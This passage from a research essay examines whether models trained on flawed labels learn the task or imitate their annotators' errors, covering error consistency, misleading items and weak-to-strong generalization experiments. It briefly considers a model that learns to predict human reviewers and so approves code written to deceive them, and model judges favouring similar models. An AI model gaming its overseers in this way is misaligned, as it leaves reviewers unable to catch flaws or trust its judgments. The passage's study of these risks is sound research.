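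Even a model that imitated the annotators' carelessness as closely as possible would pass this test. Suppose the model and the annotators each give the wrong answer at random on 20% of items. The model is then 80% accurate but agrees with the annotators on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement is again below accuracy.

The model's probabilities can't separate the truth from the annotators' errors either. If it gives an 80% probability to the label "true" for a certain kind of claim, the claims might all be true and the annotators wrong a fifth of the time, or the annotators might be perfect and only 80% of the claims true. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues show in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* that infinitely many such combinations fit the same labels. They train a classifier together with a model of each annotator's errors, and prefer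 the explanation that makes the annotators as unreliable as the labels allow. They prove that this recovers the truth if annotators are right often enough on average and their errors do not depend on the image. In one simulation, the method recovered the error patterns of four annotators who were right only 45% of the time on average. Learning the task therefore does not rule out learning about the annotators, since the trained system models both.

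Now add a systematic error. On 100 of 1,000 items, 70% of annotators make the same mistake, while on the other 900 they still make random errors 20% of the time. The annotators' overall accuracy is 75%. The model that has learned the task and the one that predicts the most likely human label now give different answers:

| Items | Learned the task: accuracy | Learned the task: agreement | Predicts annotators: accuracy | Predicts annotators: agreement |
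|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with random errors | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 100 with a common mistake | 100% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 75% | 90% | 79% |

The model that predicts annotators gets all 100 items wrong, yet its overall agreement with them is still 11 points below its accuracy. This is because 180 of the annotators' 250 mistakes are random, and these outnumber the 70 that the model repeats. Comparing agreement with the annotators' accuracy works slightly better here, because agreement is 79% and the annotators' accuracy is 75%. But if the model also made about 67 mistakes of its own on the other 900 items, agreement would fall to about 75% and the difference would disappear.

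Researchers can remove much of this noise by having many people label each test item and taking the majority answer. The random errors then disappear, and the common mistake becomes the recorded answer on all 100 items. The model that has learned the task agrees with these labels 90% of the time, while the model that predicts annotators' answers agrees 100% of the time, 10 points above its accuracy.

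Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on what any algorithm can learn from labels alone. They define an item's signal as how strongly its labels favour the correct answer, relative to how certain that answer is. On a two-option task where the correct answer is certain, the signal is (p − 0.5)/0.5, or zero if p is below 0.5. It is 0.6 on the 900 items and zero on the other 100. If a tenth of items may have no signal, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate within 5 percentage points of the best possible, however many labels it has. Training as if the labels contained no errors comes close to the best achievable guarantee.

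A model would therefore need information from somewhere other than the labels to answer those 100 items correctly. If the argument from pretraining is right, it could use a concept it already had. A good enough learner would instead give the annotators' answer if Yudkowsky is right. Under both views, the model should answer the other 900 items correctly, so its answers can distinguish the views only where most annotators share a systematic error.

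## The case that agreement rates cannot tell these apart

In both views, a model may have learned a shared error from its labels. In a third view, shared errors are weak evidence of this, because the model and the annotators judge the same items, and some items are hard or misleading for almost anyone. A model could therefore share many errors with annotators whose labels it had never seen.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but return the same sorted list for every input. Identical output doesn't show that two systems use the same strategy. Systems that use the same strategy should make similar errors, but similar errors aren't enough to show that they do. Geirhos and colleagues add that when errors coincide more often than expected by chance, something must connect the two systems, though the connection may be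 indirect. On the third view, the systems are often connected through the items they label.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. For critical systems such as reactor protection, some had separate teams each write a program to the same specification. If the programs failed on different inputs, a majority vote among them would almost always be right. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than expected.

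*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that the experiment used 27 programs and that the programmers tended to make similar mistakes. A theoretical analysis from the same period showed that, even without copying, separately written programs will fail together if some inputs are more likely than others to cause mistakes.

Different mistakes can cause failures at the same moment, as two faults often did in a NASA experiment that Bishop describes. Both faults were in the part of the program that detects broken sensors, and both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed.

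### Error consistency between people and machines

In the main experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. Sixteen standard image networks classified the same pictures. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, error consistency (κ) averaged 0.331 between people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 against people and 0.711 against ResNet-50. The highest value for any pair, 0.793, was between two networks, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

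Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks seemed to use fairly similar strategies. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021), which three of the same researchers worked on, offered another explanation. Meding and colleagues tested 11 very different networks on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet. All or nearly all the networks were right on 46.0% of the images and wrong on another 11.5%. After the researchers removed both groups of images, κ between different networks often fell close to zero. Part of that fall comes from using the networks' own answers to decide which images to remove. Meding and colleagues point out, however, that the networks could still have agreed on the images that remained.

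People recognise some of this difficulty too. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one that the networks always got right and one that the networks always got wrong, and people picked out the harder image 81% of the time.

Later studies of image classification still find a gap between people and machines. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images for testing newer vision models, reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people, and concludes that they still behave quite differently. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for a later experiment with 52 networks. People were still more consistent with each other than with the networks, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second best. Klein and colleagues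 recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge and an accuracy of around 75%.

They also show that κ must be low when two judges differ greatly in accuracy. If annotators are right on 75% of items and a model on 95%, κ is only about 0.27 even when the annotators miss every item the model misses. A low κ can therefore reflect a difference in accuracy rather than in strategy.

Results for language models vary with the task. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared models' and people's errors on six tests of reading charts. All the models fell far short of the consistency found among people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found much closer similarities in everyday reasoning. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, one model's answers correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as the participants'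 answers did with their own. Questions that are confusing in themselves could produce the same similarities in systems that reason differently, so these results don't establish the "shared mechanisms" mentioned in the paper's subtitle.

### Shared difficulty

The simplest alternative explanation is that the same items are hard for both the model and the annotators. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models and people on Dutch word puzzles and found that both did better when the answer was a familiar word. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one as sexist or not. The models, some trained on the annotators' labels and others only given instructions, made more errors on comments that divided the annotators.

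Difficulty can help predict whether an annotator will make an error without helping predict which wrong answer they will give. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, trained a program to predict which of 42,611 ratings of search results were wrong. The program used features of the search, such as its popularity, along with the annotator's past record and the time they spent. Depending on the application, it gave a wrong rating a higher risk score than a correct one 65% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

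Suppose a model and an annotator each know the answer to 60% of the items on a two-option task. They guess on the other 40%, which are the same items for both, and their guesses are independent. Over 1,000 items:

| | Annotator right | Annotator wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model and the annotator are each 80% accurate, and they agree on 80% of items. If their errors fell on random items, they would be expected to agree on 68%, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.375. This is slightly above the average between people in the 2020 experiment with shape and texture. The model repeats half of the annotator's errors, compared with the fifth expected by chance, even though their guesses are independent.

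One sign of shared difficulty is that, within the group of hard items, the model's errors don't depend on the annotator's. Among the 400 hard items in the example, the model is wrong half the time whether the annotator is right or wrong. Another sign is that the model's answers change when the task is repeated. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend running the same labelling task many times because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the shared errors come from guessing, the model will share different errors with the annotator on different runs.

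A model's written reasoning may not show what it has learned. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote for the same question in English and in another language. When the answers matched but the reasoning differed, the question tended to be hard, and shared errors are also concentrated in hard questions.

Two models can find the same comments difficult but make different errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too many comments as sexist, including religious advice about modesty, while smaller models trained on the labels missed implicit sexism. Their overall scores were fairly close. But on a two-option task, a model that wrongly flags harmless comments and one that misses sexist comments can never make the same error. Bishop reports a similar case in which one program's fault always produced a 1 and another's always produced a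 0, so the two never failed together.

### Misleading items

Some items lead most judges to the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models' shared mistakes often came from an attractive but incorrect option. Instructions can also cause shared mistakes. In several of the software experiments, incomplete or ambiguous specifications were the main cause of shared faults. Annotation guidelines could similarly mislead both annotators and a model that receives the guidelines as a prompt.

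Suppose 80% of the items on a two-option task are easy, and the model and the annotators each get 5% of these wrong. The other 20% are misleading, and each gets 80% of them wrong. Within each group, their errors are independent. In 1,000 items:

| Items | Model right | Annotators right | Same answer | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 760 | 760 | 724 | 2 |
| 200 misleading | 40 | 40 | 136 | 128 |
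| All 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 860 | 130 |

The model and the annotators are each 80% accurate, and they agree on 86% of items, 6 points above either accuracy, with a κ of about 0.56. The model repeats 130 of the annotators' 200 errors, or 65%. This would look like imitation on either of the comparisons that Burns and colleagues use, though the model never saw these annotators' labels.

The classifier's results in the opening table could arise in the same way. Suppose 240 of the 1,000 claims are misleading. The annotators get 200 of these wrong and the model gets 180 wrong, independently, so on average both are wrong on 150. On the other 760, the annotators make no mistakes and the model makes 70. These figures reproduce every number in the table.

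Real errors can be independent in this sense and still coincide often. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that asked for rough numerical estimates. After they subtracted a model's average error on each question, the errors left in its separate answers were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, however, the errors in two answers correlated at 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. The questions accounted for most of the error. They stress that the correlation doesn't show what caused it, which could be similar training text, the way the questions were written or mistakes in the answer key. An audit suggested that mistakes in the key were not the main source.

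When judges with no connection to the annotators keep giving the annotators' wrong answer, that is a sign the item is misleading. But an item can mislead some judges and not others. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 language models on questions in which a prominent detail suggests the wrong answer. The five pairs of models with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models, and the five least similar pairs all included Claude Opus 4.7. A comparison model should therefore be about as capable as the model under test, since otherwise the two may be misled by different items.

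### When independent judges agree more than they are right

In the two examples, shared guessing left agreement equal to accuracy, while misleading items pushed agreement above accuracy. The results differ because, as shown earlier, only the annotators' errors affect the gap between the two measures.

Divide the items into types, so that within each type the model's errors are independent of the annotators'. Let w be the share of items of a given type, p the model's error rate on that type, and q the annotators'. The annotators get a share wq of all items wrong. On these, the model repeats the error with probability p and gives the correct answer with probability 1 − p. Adding up the types gives

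g − a = Σ wq(2p − 1).

In the second example, the easy items contribute 0.80 × 0.05 × (−0.9) = −0.036 and the misleading ones 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.096, which add up to the gap of 0.06.

If errors are independent within types, a type raises agreement above the model's accuracy only if p, the model's error rate on that type, is more than one half. Agreement can therefore exceed the model's accuracy overall only if the model is wrong more than half the time on some type of item. A type on which the model guesses contributes nothing, because p is exactly one half. So if the model guesses on some types and does better than guessing on the rest, agreement can't exceed its accuracy. By the same reasoning, agreement can exceed the annotators' accuracy only if the annotators are usually wrong on some type.

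Agreement clearly above accuracy therefore rules out shared guessing as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out misleading items, because a model is usually wrong on those, as it is on items where it has learned errors. For example, a model may usually misjudge claims about supplements because it learned to from its labels, or because the claims mislead it for some other reason.

The result describes expected rates, and a small gap between agreement and accuracy can arise by chance. If guessing judges take a test of 1,000 items and the annotators miss 200, the number of those errors the model repeats will vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 7. The gap then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so agreement 2 points above accuracy would not be strong evidence against guessing.

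With more than two options, agreement still equals accuracy when the model and the annotator guess on the same items, because a model that picks at random is as likely to choose the annotator's wrong answer as the correct one. Agreement can exceed accuracy only if, on some type of item, the model chooses a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

### Comparing a model with unrelated models

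*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a successor to error consistency for language models. Unlike κ, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement, and it uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. It then corrects for the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would produce.

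That correction assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. On a misleading question, independent models would instead mostly choose the same wrong option, and CAPA would count these shared errors as similarity. A high CAPA score therefore distinguishes imitation from misleading items no better than a high κ does.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) handles this with a separate baseline for each question. To judge whether two models share unusually many errors, it measures how often the other studied models' wrong answers to each question match. If all the other models that miss a question pick option B, two more models that pick B provide little evidence of a special connection.

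Developers could apply the same idea to annotators by measuring how often models never trained on the annotators' labels repeat the annotators' errors, then comparing that rate with the trained model's. In the second example, an unrelated model repeats 65% of the errors. A trained model that also repeats 65% gives no sign of having learned from the labels, but one that repeats 90% does.

### Errors absorbed from pretraining text

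A model may have learned the annotators' mistakes before training on their labels. Pretraining text contains many of the misconceptions people hold, and annotators may have read some of the same text. A model that labels a popular myth as true could have learned the myth from the annotators' labels or from pretraining text.

Models that share training data or components can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a vision-language model and the text-only model it was built on gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Features such as a model's developer and accuracy explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often pairs of models made the same errors. Unrelated models are therefore an imperfect control, since they may have learned the same misconceptions, but they can still show that the annotators' labels were unnecessary.

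If the model picked up its errors from text on the internet, it should make them before it trains on the labels. They should also be errors that are common in text, not ones peculiar to the annotators. For example, if annotators keep misapplying an unusual rule in a project's guidelines, the model is unlikely to have learned that mistake from the internet.

### Test labels seen in training

Benchmarks often circulate online with their labels, which a model may have memorised. A model that has memorised the labels can repeat random errors as easily as systematic ones. A misleading feature or a learned pattern wouldn't lead a model to repeat random errors, because nothing in an item predicts them.

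Memorisation also breaks the assumption behind the general result, because the model's answer depends on the individual label and not only on the type of item. If the opening classifier repeated many random errors, leaked test labels would be an obvious possible cause. Developers could check by having the same annotators label new items that had never been online. If a leak was the cause, the shared random errors should fall to the level expected by chance, while errors the model had learned as patterns would remain.

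### A common default answer

When one answer is much more common than the others, judges may give it whenever they are unsure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break a forum's rules, and a model and an annotator both approve every post that doesn't clearly break the rules. Each approves all 900 acceptable posts and misses 60 of the 100 violations, independently of the other. On average, they both miss 36 of the same violations.

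The model and the annotator are each 94% accurate, and they agree on 95.2% of the posts. The model repeats 60% of the annotator's errors, and κ is about 0.57, as in the opening case. Here the model is usually wrong on violations, as indicated by the fact that all the shared errors are towards the common answer. Among the violations, the model's errors don't depend on the annotator's, because it misses 60% whether or not the annotator caught them.

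A model's default answer doesn't have to match the most common answer. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked four models which way the symbols on eye charts were pointing. Each model's errors tended towards one direction, such as right for Grok and Gemini and down for Claude. In their faster mode, the models gave the same answer 96% to 100% of the time when asked again, so repeating the question would not have shown that they were guessing. In the estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected, all 15 models showed a related bias towards about a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones.

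*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for such habits by comparing how often models gave the same wrong answer with how often they would have done so if each model's wrong answers had been shuffled among the questions. Shuffling preserves habits such as a preference for option A, but removes any connection with particular questions. The analysis covered only 46 difficult science questions, and at least one comparison, with 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. The paper interprets its results as a sign that models partly share their confident errors, possibly because of common pretraining biases, common misconceptions or flawed questions.

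### Whether the cause matters

Someone might reply that the cause doesn't matter in practice. If a model gives its annotators' wrong answers, its users are misled whether it learned those answers from labels or made the same mistakes because the items are confusing.

For Quicksort and Mergesort this reply would be correct, since they give the same output for every input. A test shows only that a model and its annotators coincide on the items in the test. The explanations make different predictions about other items and other annotators:

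| Cause of the shared errors | New items, same annotators | Same items, new annotators of similar skill |
|---|---|---|
| Errors learned from the labels | Overlap continues on the same kinds of item | Overlap falls if the new annotators have different habits |
| Shared difficulty | Overlap continues on hard items | Little change |
| Misleading items | Overlap continues where the misleading feature appears | Little change |
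| Pretraining text | Overlap continues where the misconception applies | Little change if they hold the same misconceptions |
| Test labels seen in training | Overlap falls | Overlap falls |
| Common default | Overlap continues where the rarer answer is correct | Little change if they share the default |

The difference matters most for tasks that people can't check, such as reviewing a million lines of code. If a model misses the same bugs as human reviewers because the bugs are hard to find, it should miss fewer as it becomes more capable. But if it has learned to predict the reviewers, it will keep approving whatever they would approve, including code written to deceive them.

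Comparing a model with new annotators doesn't always show where its mistakes came from. If nearly everyone makes a particular mistake, a model that learned it from labels and a model misled by the item itself will both share it with any group of people. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the training labels or examine the model's internals.

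## Do more capable models copy more or fewer of their supervisors' errors?

Yudkowsky's argument implies that a more capable model should repeat more of its annotators' systematic errors, whereas the argument from pretraining implies fewer. Researchers can test these predictions by training models of different sizes on the same flawed labels. Burns and colleagues did this in their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, where a small supervisor model labels the training data for a larger student.

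### The weak-to-strong experiment

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had been pretrained but not trained further. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. For each task, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on correct labels, then had it label a separate set of examples for the student, a larger model. They also trained a second copy of the student model on correct labels to estimate the best accuracy the student could reach, which they called the ceiling.

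They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy)/(ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

With a supervisor that is right on 60% of items and a ceiling of 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The tasks were the 22 two-option language benchmarks, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and a data set of human preferences between ChatGPT responses. OpenAI used the preference data to train reward models, which score a chatbot's outputs during its training. In the preference task, the "correct" answer is the response a person chose, so accuracy is the rate at which the model agrees with human annotators.

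Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language benchmarks, the PGR was above 20% even for very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less on chess. On human preferences, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

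Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by training through two intermediate-sized models, each of which labelled data for the next. The same method helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on preferences.

### Larger students repeated fewer errors

Burns and colleagues then measured how often students agreed with their supervisors, separating items the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. On a two-option task, agreement on the wrong items is the shared-error rate s. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors, although training rewarded them for matching the supervisor and they had more capacity to do so. The trend also held for a measure based on the students' probabilities, so it can't be explained by larger students learning the errors but ranking another answer first.

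The paper states that this happened without early stopping (ending training before a model has fully fitted its labels), but its appendix describes stopping the language runs early, based on accuracy on supervisor labels kept out of training. Agreement also fell as students got larger in the chess and preference runs, which had no early stopping, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation.

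This result contradicts the simplest version of the first view, in which larger students use their extra capacity to predict the supervisor better and so agree with it more on new items. But the result does not show that larger students are less affected by wrong labels. On a two-option task, s is the student's error rate on the items its supervisor missed, so a larger student that finds those items easier will repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors, whatever it learned from the labels.

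The ceiling model provides a better comparison, because it has the same size and pretraining as the student but never saw the supervisor's labels. Suppose a supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 items wrong. On the other 700, a small student makes 40 mistakes and a large one makes 15, whichever labels they train on. On the 300, their results depend on the labels:

| | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
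| Supervisor's errors repeated after training on correct labels | 180 | 60 |
| Supervisor's errors repeated after training on the supervisor's labels | 210 | 135 |
| Errors added by the supervisor's labels | 30 | 75 |
| Accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels | 75% | 85% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 87% | 82% |
| PGR | 62.5% | 67% |

The large student has a lower s than the small student (45% compared with 70%), lower agreement and a higher PGR, as on the language benchmarks. Yet the supervisor's labels added more than twice as many errors to the large student, because it would have answered most of the 300 items correctly if it had been trained on correct labels.

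A small image experiment in the same paper shows this pattern with real models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The students had already learned image representations without labels, and Burns and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on those representations. The weaker student reached 63.7% with correct labels and 60.7% with AlexNet's, while the stronger one reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's. Using AlexNet's labels lowered the stronger student's accuracy by 10.7 points and the weaker one's by 3.0, although the stronger student was still more accurate. This is only one pair of students, and wrong labels can reduce accuracy by carrying less information as well as by teaching specific mistakes.

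### Evidence of imitation during training

Burns and colleagues found that student models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were correct, and took this as a sign of imitation. Items that mislead both models can also produce this agreement, although guessing on the same hard items can't. Models with the same architecture and pretraining data could easily be misled by the same items, so the agreement is weak evidence of imitation.

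Changes in accuracy during training give stronger evidence. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The test items were no harder at the end than in the middle, so shared difficulty doesn't explain the fall. The student also hadn't seen any example often enough to memorise it. The most likely explanation is that it first learned the task from the labels and then learned some of the supervisor's errors.

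To see how much accuracy students lost in this way, Burns and colleagues stopped training each student when it scored best against the correct answers. This raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on the language benchmarks, where it was also 10 points better than stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels. Students on those benchmarks were therefore not most accurate when they agreed most with their supervisors. Burns and colleagues describe using the correct answers to decide when to stop as cheating, and developers can't do it on tasks where they lack those answers.

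They expect that ordinary training on unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The fall in s with student size may therefore depend on the students having had little data.

### The confidence loss

The extra training term that rewards confidence changes the target the student learns from. In ordinary training, the target is the probability the supervisor assigns to each answer. With the confidence loss it becomes

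target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

where the student's own answer counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student thus begins by learning from the labels and later relies more on itself.

Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 90% probability of being true, but the student classifies it as false. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training pushes the student towards "false". Even if the supervisor gave the claim a 100% probability, the target would be only 0.25. The method also sets the cut-off between "true" and "false" so that half of each batch falls on each side, which prevents the student from becoming confident by giving the same answer to everything. The even split works because the benchmarks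 contain equal numbers of each answer.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly reduced performance for smaller students. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because students repeated fewer of its errors. With this loss, stopping training at the best point added only about 5 points, which suggests students learned fewer errors late in training.

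In the few settings where agreement fell below the student's accuracy, the student did fit the truth better than it fit its labels, as Burns and colleagues concluded. But a student only has to correct more than half of its supervisor's errors for this to be true. The large student in the table did so, with 85% accuracy and 82% agreement, even though training on its supervisor's labels added 75 errors.

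The drop in s between ordinary training and training with the confidence loss is more informative. The students, test items and labels are the same in both cases, so shared difficulty can't account for the drop. The drop therefore shows that some of the errors students repeat after ordinary training are avoidable. However, the confidence loss contains no information about which answers are correct. It reinforces the student's early predictions, including any that reflect misconceptions learned from pretraining text.

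### Errors that are easy to copy

A large language model may have trouble predicting a smaller one's mistakes. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the mistakes are easier to predict.

Burns and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones,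 recovering roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

The next experiment varied which items were mislabelled while keeping the number of wrong labels fixed. The wrong labels went to random items, the longest or shortest items, or those on which the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently right. The students' accuracy varied widely between these cases. Students learned to mislabel the longest items much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes, which supports the first view's claim that a simple, predictable error is easy to learn.

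In their last test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. So a student that can easily predict its supervisor learns to do so, at least when every question includes the supervisor's answer. Real models would have to infer what a person would say, which is harder, but a model trained on human text has had a lot of practice at that.

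### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

If students improve by not copying errors, the amount they disagree with a supervisor might show how much they have improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem of this kind for tasks where the answer is a number. They measure error by the average squared difference from the truth, and call the average squared difference between student and supervisor the misfit. Under certain assumptions,

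student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student's gain is therefore at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor.

Suppose the correct answer is 10 on every item, and the student can only give the same number for all of them. The supervisor answers 8 on half the items and 14 on the other half, so its average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The student fits these labels best by answering 11, which gives a misfit (average squared difference from the labels) of 9 and a squared error of 1. The student can't reproduce the variation in the supervisor's answers, but it does copy their average upward bias of 1.

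The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The student can represent the correct answers exactly.
- If the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training adjusts only a network's final linear layer.
- Training finds the function that best fits the supervisor's labels over all possible items.

The proof is geometric. Training finds the function nearest to the supervisor among those the student can learn. The truth is also in this set, and the set contains all weighted averages of its members, so the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

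A more general version of the theorem covers a student that can represent the truth only approximately and trains on a limited sample, but it adds error terms. These terms matter in practice. When Charikar and colleagues trained models to predict a chemical property of molecules, the student's error exceeded the simple theorem's bound with all eight supervisors they reported. Still, the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

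Disagreement with the supervisor is a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the amount of disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The amount of disagreement alone therefore could not show whether the student was better or worse than its supervisor.

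The theorem does not cover classification, where a student's gain over its supervisor can equal their disagreement rate but not exceed it. When the two disagree, the student gains an item if it corrects the supervisor and loses one if it makes a new mistake, so its gain is the disagreement rate minus twice the rate of new mistakes. The large student in the earlier table disagrees with its supervisor on 180 items, correcting 165 errors and making 15 new ones, for a net gain of 150.

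Later theory has focused on why students fail to copy their supervisors' errors. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), earlier work showed that students can improve when they cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups other explanations by whether the student has more capacity than its supervisor, trains under tighter constraints or stops early. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that results like the theorem often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why the student usually needs to be larger than its supervisor.

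A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its labels are. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors a particular student copies, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. It also proves that, for students like those in the theorem, the same amount of overlap among several supervisors' errors can lead to a range of student errors.

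### Similarity before training

Goel and colleagues asked whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language benchmarks with the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how similar each pair's errors were using CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance.

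Goel and colleagues found that students gained much less from supervisors that made errors similar to their own, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. A large part of this came from differences in accuracy. After controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. They stress that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

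They also sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. Because these tasks have only two options, the student repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28%. Difficulty doesn't obviously explain those errors, because the same model answered the items correctly after training on correct labels. But some of the 28% may be due to chance, since two training runs on identical labels would also differ on some items.

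When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that students both learn from their supervisors and draw on what they already know. Discouraging a student from agreeing with its supervisor could therefore remove useful knowledge along with errors.

More capable models can also share errors for reasons unrelated to supervision. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they think difficulty explains little of the trend. If a future student and its supervisor are both highly capable, they may share more errors than today's pairs, even if the student copies nothing.

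Similarity between models' errors also distorts grading. Language models that judged free-text answers without an answer key gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

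### Relabelling ImageNet

Image classification offers some evidence for the opposite trend. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its creators searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked annotators whether the class was present. Each picture received one label, even if it showed several of the classes. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and keyboard might be labelled "desktop computer" because a search for that class had found it.

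*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Six models proposed labels, and five people judged each proposal. An image could now have several valid labels, and a classifier was correct if it gave any of them. The score against the old labels is in effect an agreement rate, while the score against the new ones is closer to accuracy.

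Each extra point scored on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the classifiers tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Much of the better classifiers' apparent progress came from matching the old labels more closely, without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

Beyer and colleagues looked at images with more than one valid label. They calculated how often a classifier would match the original ImageNet label if it knew every valid label and picked one at random. For "desktop computer" images, this was 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, a leading classifier, matched the original label 71.1% of the time, and VGG16, an older network, 60.0%. Across 253 classes where the choice of label was often ambiguous, the best classifiers matched the original label more often than random choice would, so they had learned something about how ImageNet's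 creators chose labels.

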